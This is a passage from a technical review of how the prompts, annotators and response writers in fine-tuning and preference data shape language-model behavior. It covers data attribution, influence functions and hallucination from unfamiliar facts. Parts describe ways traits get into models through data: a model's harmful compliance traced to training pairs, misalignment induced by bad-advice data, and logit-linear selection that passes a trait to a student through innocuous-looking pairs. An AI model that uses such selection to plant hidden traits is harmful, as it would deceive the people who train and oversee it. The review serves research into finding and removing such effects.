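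It still doesn't show that Reddit users are a more lighthearted population. They vote on comments under other people's posts, where a joke may entertain thousands of readers, and nobody instructs them to reward helpfulness. The HH-RLHF workers were choosing between replies to their own requests. The same person could reasonably upvote a joke on Reddit and reject it as a reply to their own request. The responses also differ. People wrote the Reddit comments, and they may be funnier than the 2022 models that wrote HH-RLHF's replies.

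Jokes also raise a response's chances in Chatbot Arena, where models wrote all the responses, so human authorship can't be the whole explanation. But Arena's visitors, like Reddit's voters, are volunteers who reward whatever they please, so the comparison doesn't show whether the kind of person or the kind of setting matters. To find out, researchers could give Reddit users and hired annotators identical instructions and have them judge the same pairs of responses, half to Reddit posts and half to requests to an assistant. If both groups chose jokes for the posts and rejected them for the requests, the prompts would be responsible.

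Prompts can also make a label misleading. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasize sustainability win 34 points less often, the largest such effect among the examples Movva and colleagues list for that dataset, even though 75 percent of the annotators describe themselves as politically center or left. The examples suggest that these responses won less often because sustainability was irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model trained on those labels could learn to penalize the topic even when users ask about it.

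### Changing the prompts under a fixed judge

Reinforcement learning can isolate the effect of the prompts much better. PPO trains the assistant on answers it writes itself, so Ivison and colleagues could change the prompts while keeping the same reward model and the same starting assistant, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2.

They first tried to improve performance on grade-school math. They trained on prompts from the training half of GSM8K, on math prompts collected from various datasets, or on 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts. The best run used the GSM8K prompts and a 70-billion-parameter reward model and raised accuracy from 46 to 62 percent. The choice of prompts explains only part of that gain, because PPO on about 60,000 general UltraFeedback prompts also improved accuracy, to 58 percent in the best run.

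The benefit also depended on which reward model labeled the data. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, both sets of math prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts, perhaps because the reward model scored unfamiliar requests poorly. A team that tested only this small reward model would have concluded that targeted prompts make results worse.

For the second experiment, aimed at general performance, Ivison and colleagues added 20,000 math and 20,000 coding prompts to those in UltraFeedback, then cut the pool back to its original size.

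| Reward model | Math, general prompts | Math, mixed prompts | Overall, general prompts | Overall, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, trained on several datasets | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, trained on UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, trained on several datasets | 51.5 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The overall average fell every time, but by less than a point, and math did not consistently improve. Truthfulness and safety also changed little. With the larger UltraFeedback reward model, truthfulness fell from 72.3 to 71.0 and safety rose from 91.9 to 92.7. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough to cover math and code.

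However, the overall average dropped from 65.8 to 58.9 in a repeat of the swap with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the larger UltraFeedback reward model. Reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6 and truthfulness from 72.8 to 62.4. Drops this large could come from one failed training run, and we can't tell without repeated seeds. The result is still a reason not to treat "little effect overall" as a general rule.

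He et al. varied the prompts for DPO while keeping the judge fixed. They had five models answer each prompt, scored the answers from 0 to 9, and sorted the prompts by how much the scores varied. Prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less worked best, beating higher-variance prompts by 3.7 points on one chat benchmark and 4.6 on another. Using longer conversations as prompts helped only with follow-up questions.

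Selecting prompts this way also selects the responses, because a low-variance prompt is one that the five models answered about equally well. The gain may therefore come from comparing responses of similar quality rather than from the prompts themselves. The gain is also consistent with the finding that models need varied responses to learn about values, because two responses can both score 8 even if only one hedges.

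When He and colleagues combined their improvements, better annotation added 1.78 points, prompt selection 1.07 and better response pairs 2.46. Prompt selection contributed least, but these gains depend on the options the team tried. Selecting among prompts from two similar chat collections changes the prompts much less than moving from homework to medical advice would.

### Which tasks the open datasets contain

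Public preference datasets usually differ in their mix of tasks as well as their annotators. Djuhera and colleagues used a Llama model to assign every prompt in five datasets to a task category. The ORPO mix in the table combines other open datasets, and HelpSteer2 has human ratings.

| Task | Tülu 3 mixture | UltraFeedback | ORPO mix | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
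| Math | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Coding | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Advice seeking | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Everything else | 10.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 21.8% |

Responses to requests for advice are an obvious place to look for flattery and excessive caution, but such requests are rare in all four datasets. HelpSteer2 has the highest share of advice prompts but only about 700 of them, while the Tülu 3 mixture has about 8,500 despite its lower share. An average over all prompts would also barely reflect changes in the responses to advice prompts. If a new annotator changed the rate of flattery in those responses by 20 points, the average over prompts distributed like the Tülu 3 mixture would move by only 0.6 points.

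In experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, the Tülu 3 mixture led to higher scores than the ORPO mix on a test of harder competition math problems, but the ORPO mix led to higher scores on grade-school math with both of the models they trained. The Tülu 3 mixture has a smaller share of math prompts but more than three times as many math pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the absolute number of examples matters more than the share, but only the competition results support this.

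The fifth dataset contains only coding prompts, each with a working program and a deliberately buggy version. Training on it can change a model's behavior on tasks far from coding. After DPO on this data, a Llama model's TruthfulQA score rose from 46.8 to 56.2, while its accuracy on science questions fell from 55.0 to 45.1. A Qwen model trained on the same pairs changed by less than a point on both tests. Knowing the task mix alone would not have been enough to predict either result.

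The team got a similarly puzzling result when it adjusted the task mix directly. Adding 17,000 math and coding pairs to a filtered mixture of 170,000 raised the Llama model's score by about 1 point on each of two math tests, but by 2.4 points on TruthfulQA. A control run with 17,000 randomly chosen pairs added instead would have shown whether the gains came from the math and coding tasks or from having more data.

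### Training on responses without their prompts

An and colleagues removed the prompts entirely. They compared base models trained on responses alone, a 2024 method they call Response Tuning, with models trained on both requests and responses.

Before tuning, people judged 5 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies acceptable. Training on Dolly's responses alone raised this to 87 percent, and training on the prompts and responses together raised it to 96 percent. The models trained without prompts missed more details. On a test that breaks each request into separate requirements, Llama met 36 percent of them before tuning, 69 percent after training on only the responses in the Alpaca dataset, and 77 percent when the prompts were included.

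The experiment on refusals shows more clearly what the prompts contribute. An and colleagues added 500 refusals to sets of 1,000 ordinary responses and again trained models with and without the prompts, using four base models and three datasets. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the models trained without prompts refused 60 percent of unsafe requests, and those trained with prompts refused 85 percent. Both groups wrongly refused about 19 percent of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, so including the prompts helped the models recognize unsafe requests without making them refuse harmless ones more often.

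The averages hide large differences between combinations of model and response source. With Alpaca's responses, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model refused 88 percent of unsafe requests when trained without prompts and 92 percent when trained with them. With Dolly's responses, Mistral 7B refused 39 percent without prompts and 87 percent with them. In one combination, the model trained without prompts refused more.

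The choice of prompts may still matter despite these results, because a response carries traces of the request it answers. The request behind a three-day itinerary for Paris is obvious, and the added refusals often mention the subject of the request, such as cruelty to animals. Deleting the requests removed the explicit link between request and response, but the responses still reflected which topics people had asked about and how often.

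Another test came closer to removing the prompt distribution itself. An and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 excerpts from news articles, which nobody had written in reply to a request, after GPT-4o had tidied them and made their tone conversational. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model. The models trained on Dolly scored 3.39 without the prompts and 3.54 with them. A base model can apparently learn to answer like an assistant from almost any suitable text, so a general quality score is a poor way to detect the effect of changing the prompts. That effect would have been obvious from Mistral's refusals after training on Dolly.

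## Estimating each source's influence without retraining

Retraining gives the most direct evidence about a source, but the number of runs grows quickly. The preference data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, contains responses from 20 language models. Leaving out one model's responses at a time, with five seeds per arm, would take 100 training runs plus five on the full data. Leaving out each pair in turn would take another 950.

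Methods that need less compute than retraining analyze the dataset directly or use an existing model to score each example. They can show how two sources differ and identify examples worth testing. They can't establish that a source caused a behavior, because that depends on how a model trained without the source would behave, and getting that model requires retraining.

### Describing what the labels reward

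The feature-description method of Movva and colleagues doesn't involve training an assistant at all. It has four steps.

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives the difference between the two responses, $e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$. The researchers leave out the prompt, because including it did not improve predictions of the label.

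2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features. Only about four features are active for a typical pair.

3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 held-out pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values.

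4. A logistic regression relates each feature to the labels while holding length constant:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, both in standard deviations. If $\beta_j$ is 0.4, increasing the feature by one standard deviation raises an even chance of winning to about 60 percent. In Chatbot Arena, responses with headings, lists and bold text won 19 points more often after the correction for length.

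Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the features predict labels. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen win receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen loss, and guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 across the seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. Their improvement over chance was therefore about two thirds of the reward model's, and they may miss the behavior under study.

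The descriptions have some connection to annotators' reasons. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and 60 percent of those explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

Even so, Movva and colleagues warn that the features correlate with the annotators' choices but may not have caused them. If careful responses tend to have both headings and better content, the regression will attribute the annotators' choices to the headings, even if the content caused them. A model trained on the labels can still learn to favor headings, so correlates matter for predicting what training might do.

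The method suits a label swap because the features come from the responses alone. A team can learn and name the features once, then run the regression separately on the human labels and the model labels. If hedging has a negative coefficient for the human labels and a coefficient near zero for the model labels, the two label sources reward hedging differently on those pairs. For a response swap, the team could pair each human answer with a model answer to the same prompt and see which features separate them. Factual errors are harder to study this way. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding, before their analysis.

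### Matching a change in behavior to training pairs

Feature description uses only the text and the labels. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri also used a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to connect training pairs to a change in its behavior. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports their experiment on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it complied with many of them if they came with a formatting constraint, such as "no more than 50 words".

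The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied. They ran both responses to each prompt through the SFT model, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of these differences is the behavior-change vector:

$$v_{\text{behavior}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i^{\text{DPO}}) - a(x_i, y_i^{\text{SFT}})\right]$$

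where $a(x, y)$ is the average activation for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Every training pair gets a vector of the same kind, from its chosen and rejected responses:

$$v_d = a(x_d, y_c) - a(x_d, y_r)$$

The score of a pair is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_{\text{behavior}} \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_{\text{behavior}}\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the five highest-scoring pairs, which scored 0.57 to 0.59, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response was the refusal.

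To check the vector, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with more harmful requests that had a formatting constraint, but its answers to requests without one barely changed. This shows that the vector represents the behavior, but not that the high-scoring pairs taught the model that behavior.

They removed the 30,000 highest-scoring of the dataset's 378,000 pairs and repeated DPO. The rate of harmful responses fell by 63 percent. When they instead kept those pairs and swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell by 78 percent, and performance on grade-school math dropped slightly. The label swap is more informative about annotators, because removing the pairs also removes many harmful requests.

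Scoring the whole dataset cost about \$30 in computing time once the vector was ready. A gradient-based method cost about \$320 and a language-model judge \$500, and both reduced the behavior less when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs. (Both did better than the probe at the smallest number of removals.)

Xiao and Aranguri needed a model that had already acquired the behavior. Logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced, needs only a system prompt $s$ that describes the behavior, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. It scores a pair by how much more that prompt raises a teacher model's log-probability of the chosen response than of the rejected one:

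$$w = \log\frac{p(y_c \mid x, s)}{p(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y_r \mid x, s)}{p(y_r \mid x)}$$

Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give a student the behavior even when the student is from a different model family and the dataset contains no Spanish.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, such as the model's loss on a set of test pairs, and $\theta$ the model's weights. The influence of a training example $z$ on $f$ is

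$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta)$$

The last factor, $\nabla \ell(z, \theta)$, is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and training on $z$ moves the weights in the opposite direction. The Hessian, $H$, measures how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in directions of high curvature, where moving the weights would raise the loss on the other examples more. The first factor, $\nabla f(\theta)$, converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in $f$.

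For example, suppose a model has a single weight, trained to represent the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and its loss on each example is half the squared error. The weight settles at the average, 4. The Hessian is 1, so the influence of the last example on the weight is 10 − 4 = 6. Removing that example lowers its coefficient in the average loss from 1/5 to 0, so the estimated change in the weight is −6/5, which would bring it down to 2.8. Retraining without the 10 would give 2.5. The estimate is off because it scales up the effect of a tiny change to approximate complete removal.

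For a language model, $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) approximates it for a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and compresses each example's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took about 11 hours and the influence calculation took 92 seconds.

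They flipped some of the human labels in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF to imitate a biased annotator. In one version, they flipped 6.6 percent of the labels to favor longer responses, and in another, 4.2 percent to favor sycophantic ones. They then looked for pairs that raised the reward model's loss on a small validation set that didn't have the bias. The AUC for finding the flipped labels was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that score each pair.

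The method also found suspicious labels in the original data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels it scored as most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. They judged 38 of the flagged labels correct and considered the other 15 pairs ties, so deleting every high-scoring label would discard many good ones.

The results depend heavily on the validation set. The search that produced the 100 labels used a validation set in which the better response was always concise, so "harmful" here means harmful to a preference for concise answers. With a validation set from HelpSteer2, the AUC dropped to 0.62. If a team validates with model-labeled pairs and finds that the human labels do more harm, it may only have found that the two label sources disagree.

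### Why different scores disagree

Influence functions and activation-based scores often rank the same examples differently, and approximation error is only one reason. Li, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) that every score depends on a measure of the behavior, a change to the training example, and an assumption about how the model would then train. In their test on a small image classifier, where they could compute the effects exactly, removing an example and giving it more weight still produced different rankings. Before comparing two scores, a team should therefore check that both estimate the effect of the same change.

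Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Influence* that the influence formula reduces to roughly the probe score when the Hessian and the matrix that describes how activations depend on the weights are both replaced by identity matrices. This approximation is much faster to compute. The simplest activation-based method scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to invert the Hessian.

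The fast methods work best when the training examples resemble the behavior. Kowal and colleagues trained models on several datasets that were half ordinary and half bad, and tested them for malicious answers to unrelated questions. The fast methods did well when the bad half consisted of medical advice or opinions. When it consisted of incorrect math solutions, the simplest method sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. An incorrect solution doesn't look malicious, so only a method that estimates how training on it would change the model can detect its effect.

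### From example scores to a score for a source

The obvious way to score a source is to add up the scores of its examples:

$$S_k = \sum_{i \in \text{source } k} s_i$$

The total depends on the size of the source, so it helps to report the mean and the number of high-scoring examples as well. In this invented case, the three measures lead to different conclusions:

| Source | Pairs | Scores | Total | Mean | Pairs in the top 100 |
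|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 5 for 100 pairs, 0 for the rest | 500 | 0.05 | 100 |
| B | 50,000 | 0.02 for every pair | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0 |

Source B has twice the effect of source A when the scores of all pairs are added up. No single pair in B stands out, though, so A looks responsible if the team reads only the highest-scoring pairs.

Aden-Ali and colleagues represent each training example and each behavior as a vector. Most examples correlate only very weakly, positively or negatively, with a given behavior, but thousands of weak positive correlations can together produce it. A search for the worst examples would then find little to remove, which may be why Blank and colleagues could not filter sycophancy out of the OLMo 3 preference data.

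Adding up the scores doesn't fully solve the problem, because small errors add up too. If each of the 50,000 scores in source B has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the total has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 224$, so a total of 1,000 is still convincing. But if the scoring method slightly favors long responses and gives every pair in B an extra 0.02, that bias alone would produce the whole total. Comparing totals for human and model sources is especially prone to this kind of error because their responses differ so much in length and wording.

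A sum also ignores interactions between individual examples and between sources. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes two near-duplicates, whose shared effect the sum counts twice, and proposes adding a term for every pair of examples in the group.

The sum can also be too small. In the one-weight model, the example 4 equals the average, so its influence is zero. The predicted weight after removing both 4 and 10 is therefore 2.8, the same as the prediction for removing 10 alone. The actual weight would be 2, the average of the remaining numbers.

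Xiao and Aranguri scored each of the 20 response models in the OLMo 2 data by the share of its chosen responses that appeared among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. They then dropped every pair that contained a response from any of the four models with the largest shares, and retrained. This reduced the harmful behavior by up to 84 percent.

That figure doesn't show which four models were responsible. Four ways of scoring the pairs each picked a different set of four. Dropping four models was also a much larger change than removing 30,000 pairs. If all 20 models appeared equally often, it would remove about 37 percent of the dataset, compared with 8 percent in the earlier test.

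The shares also mix the influence of the response source with that of the label source. GPT-4o picked the chosen responses, so a model that complied with harmful requests would get a large share only if GPT-4o preferred its answers to refusals. As in an ablation, the comparison is least confounded when all the sources answered the same prompts.

### Checking a score by retraining

Checking any score requires removing the flagged examples, retraining, and comparing the result with a model trained without an equal number of random examples. With five seeds for each of these arms and five for the full dataset, this takes 15 runs, compared with 105 to test 20 sources one by one.

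In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran a careful version of this check, with 12 seeds per arm. They trained an OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. About 45 percent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing the 20 percent of examples with the highest influence scores lowered that figure to about 40 percent, and removing the 20 percent with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing a random 20 percent barely changed it.

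The scores therefore contained information about which examples mattered, though the largest reduction was only 5 points. The results hardly changed when Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant. Training on low-scoring examples alone still produced a misaligned model, so a low score did not mean that an example was harmless. Scores worked best for the model used to compute them and only partly carried over to others, so a team that saves money by scoring data with a small model should still run the check on the model it plans to release.

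The same kind of control supports logit-linear selection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on the selected pairs increased the target trait more than DPO on a random subset did.

The effect of selecting training examples can be hard to judge without a comparison model trained on a random subset of the same size. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant's human-written conversations, which raised its score for malicious answers from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5 percent of examples that a fast activation-based method ranked safest, the score was 0.8, with no loss in conversational ability. But a model trained on much less data may stay closer to its starting score whichever examples it sees. Training on a random 5 percent would show how much the selection contributed.

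A second, matched control is useful for studying sources. If most of the flagged pairs are human-labeled medical questions, the team should also remove an equal number of random human-labeled medical questions in a separate arm. A difference between the two arms can't come from losing medical prompts or human labels in general.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, show why filtering should be compared with removing examples at random. They fine-tuned an OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored the examples with influence functions, probes, other activation-based methods and a language-model judge, then removed the highest-scoring 10 or 25 percent. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing random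 examples, with refusal the main exception.

The scoring methods weren't simply broken. Rosser and Lee also tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, removing half of the examples each time.

| Method used to choose the 6,000 removals | Risky-advice examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
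| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Activation differences found slightly fewer of the bad examples than influence functions did, but removing the examples selected by activation differences reduced the behavior more. How well a method finds bad examples is therefore not a reliable measure of how much removing its selections will change the model.

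One apparent success on the larger dataset was also misleading. Removing the examples that a probe had flagged for references to ethical frameworks reduced such references, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant, and it scored like the starting model on the other behaviors too. Any check should therefore also test general ability.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the behaviors were already present in the starting model and almost any assistant data would bring them out. Every behavior except refusal also appeared, some more weakly, after training on coding problems alone. When filtering fails, a team can run the same test by training on an unrelated part of the data. If the behavior still appears, the flagged source may not have been necessary.

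## Tracing factual errors and hedging

Training on an accurate demonstration can make a model less accurate if the demonstration contains facts that are new to the model. The effect varies between models because a fact that appears thousands of times in one model's pretraining data may be missing from another's. Checking whether a dataset's answers are correct will therefore miss one of the main ways demonstrations cause errors.

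### Learning to assert unfamiliar facts

Suppose the question in a demonstration is "Where is Benedict?" and the answer is "Hubbard County". If the fact appeared often in pretraining, the model can lower its loss by recalling it. Otherwise it has to memorize the answer or learn a more general habit, such as producing a plausible place name whenever the question is about a location. That habit would carry over to other questions the model can't answer. The hypothesis is that SFT on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to assert things it hasn't learned, even when every demonstration is true. Both human experts and stronger teacher models can supply such facts. Training a model on its own answers introduces fewer of them, although those answers also repeat its existing errors.

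Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using a PaLM 2 base model and short questions about people, places and works. They put each question to the pretrained model under ten different prompts and counted the fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even in 16 random samples per prompt. Of the facts tested, 36 percent were unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

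Accuracy on held-out questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorized everything, and the unknown examples had become harmful. A linear fit summarizes the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

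Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the examples are known and half are unknown, a model that has learned all the known ones and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6 percent. Once it has learned the unknown ones too, the predicted score drops to 36.4 percent.

The damage was much larger when all the training facts were unknown. On questions that the pretrained model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6 percent with early stopping to 55.8 percent after 50 passes. Training only on the best-known facts kept it above 98 percent. Over the whole test set, however, training on facts that the model got right only some of the time gave higher accuracy than training on the best-known facts (43.6 percent, against 40.5).

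This experiment changed the questions along with the answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, kept the questions fixed and changed only the answers to the unfamiliar ones, which makes theirs a response swap. Their idea is that a model can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions easily, so it learns the single distribution of answers that fits all of them best:

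$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training target for example $i$. At test time, the model should fall back on this blind guess whenever a question is unfamiliar.

"Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate" describes fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across the letters, while the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved toward the same half-B, half-C split. In a trivia version, one model was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave wrong answers more often as the test questions became less familiar. A second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as test questions became less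 familiar. A third was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but without any link to familiarity, and its use of the phrase didn't depend on whether the test question was familiar.

The third model matters when teaching hedging with human demonstrations. Human experts hedge where they are unsure, and a teacher model, at best, hedges where it is unsure. Neither pattern necessarily matches the gaps in the student's knowledge, and when it doesn't, the student may learn how often to hedge but not when.

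Kang and colleagues found the same fallback with reinforcement learning. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so the expected score for answering was $5q - 3$, where $q$ is the probability of being right. For a blind guess among four options, that is −1.75. When "I don't know" also scored −3, guessing was the better choice, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it scored 0, answering had the higher expected score only if $q$ was above 0.6, and the model abstained. A judge who treats an honest "I don't know" as no better than a wrong answer is in effect using the rule that scored both −3.

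### Guessing or forgetting

After fine-tuning, a model may answer wrongly because it guessed at something it never knew or because it lost a fact it used to know. The original hypothesis is about guessing, but Gekhman and colleagues found the most striking drop in accuracy on facts the model had known.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models to find out why models forget known facts. They trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96 percent.

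They then invented locations and assigned each one to a real country. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names looked real, while codes never lowered it by more than 4 points at any dataset size. Both kinds of name train the model to give a country for an unfamiliar place, so if that caused the drop, both should have lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

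Their explanation is interference. In a simplified model of memory, each place has an internal vector $k$, and learning that a new place is in country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u$ the output direction for each country and $\bar{u}$ their average under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. Bergadena overlaps with Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan toward Greece. A random code overlaps with almost nothing.

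Names that were partly real and partly code fell in between. With 10,000 invented places, the losses were 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixed names, and 10.3 for fully name-like places, the same order as their overlap with real cities before training. This pattern doesn't quite rule out the older hypothesis, since a habit of guessing might also spread more readily to names that resemble the training examples. It is harder for that hypothesis to explain why the model's internal representations of real places shifted by about 11 percent with name-like training data and 5 percent with codes.

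None of this contradicts Kang and colleagues, who studied questions the model couldn't answer to begin with. A swap experiment should use two test sets, one of facts the starting model knew and one of facts it didn't. Errors on the first set count as forgetting. The second set should be used to measure how often the model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined.

Model-written demonstrations can cause forgetting too. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, and accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0 to 79.5 percent. When they added a penalty for departing from the predictions of an earlier, frozen copy of the model, accuracy rose to 85.2 percent, and the model's general answers were no worse. The same data therefore lowered or raised factual accuracy depending on the training method, so changing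 the method could easily reverse a comparison of human and model writers.

### The prompt's part and the writer's

A prompt determines whether an answer needs facts at all. The writer determines whether those facts are new to the student. If $u(x)$ is the chance that a writer's answer to prompt $x$ asserts something the student doesn't know, the share of demonstrations with unfamiliar facts is

$$\sum_x \Pr(x)\,u(x)$$

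In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 prompts, 40 percent ask for facts. Human experts include an unfamiliar fact in 30 percent of their answers to those prompts, and the student does so in 5 percent of its own. The experts therefore produce 1,200 answers with an unfamiliar fact and the student produces 200, a gap of 1,000. If only 10 percent of the prompts ask for facts, the counts fall to 300 and 50, and the gap to 250. The writers behave the same way in both cases, but a team using the second set of prompts would find a much smaller source effect, and a team whose prompts all asked for stories might find none.

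To estimate $u$, a team has to test the student. Kaplan and colleagues did this for Alpaca. They had a language model flag the examples that contained facts, turned those facts into short questions, and checked whether the untuned model could answer them. A team could do the same for each writer's answers before training.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) varied the shares of known and unknown facts separately for different types of knowledge. Errors rose most when all the training data for one type was unknown to the model, even if there was little of it, and they spread to unrelated question sets. A few hundred expert answers in a field entirely new to the student model could therefore cause more errors than the same number of unfamiliar facts scattered over many fields. This is another reason to count sources within each kind of prompt, since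 an average over the whole dataset may not be enough.

Some developers now filter demonstrations by familiarity. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on a training method unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name, lists this among current remedies, along with softer training targets that discourage overconfidence. If filtering removes more human-written answers than model-written ones, the human-written and model-written arms no longer have the same prompts.

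### Human answers against the model's own

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) came closest to making the swap needed to test the hypothesis. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 OpenAssistant prompts, each paired with its best human answer. For a second model, they replaced the human answers with ones the pretrained Llama wrote after seeing five human examples. For a third, they replaced only the answers to prompts that required facts. They measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a response into individual claims and calculates the percentage that are correct.

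| Source of answers | Biographies: correct claims | Biographies: false claims per response | Fact-based AlpacaEval prompts: correct claims | FAVA prompts: correct claims | Preferred over the human-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44.7% | 26.8 | 38.6% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| The pretrained model | 48.5% | 20.6 | 42.0% | 53.3% | 48.1% |
| The pretrained model for fact-based prompts, people for the rest | 49.5% | 19.5 | 41.4% | 54.2% | 51.2% |

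Training on the model's own answers led to clearly fewer false claims in biographies. The percentage of correct claims also rose on the AlpacaEval prompts, but not on FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge-heavy requests, where the human-trained model was slightly ahead. Differences of a point on so few prompts are too small to favor either model. The third row is the most informative because only the answers to fact-based prompts changed. This kept nearly all the benefit without lowering general quality, as one would expect if the problem is the facts that people supply rather than their style or how they follow instructions.

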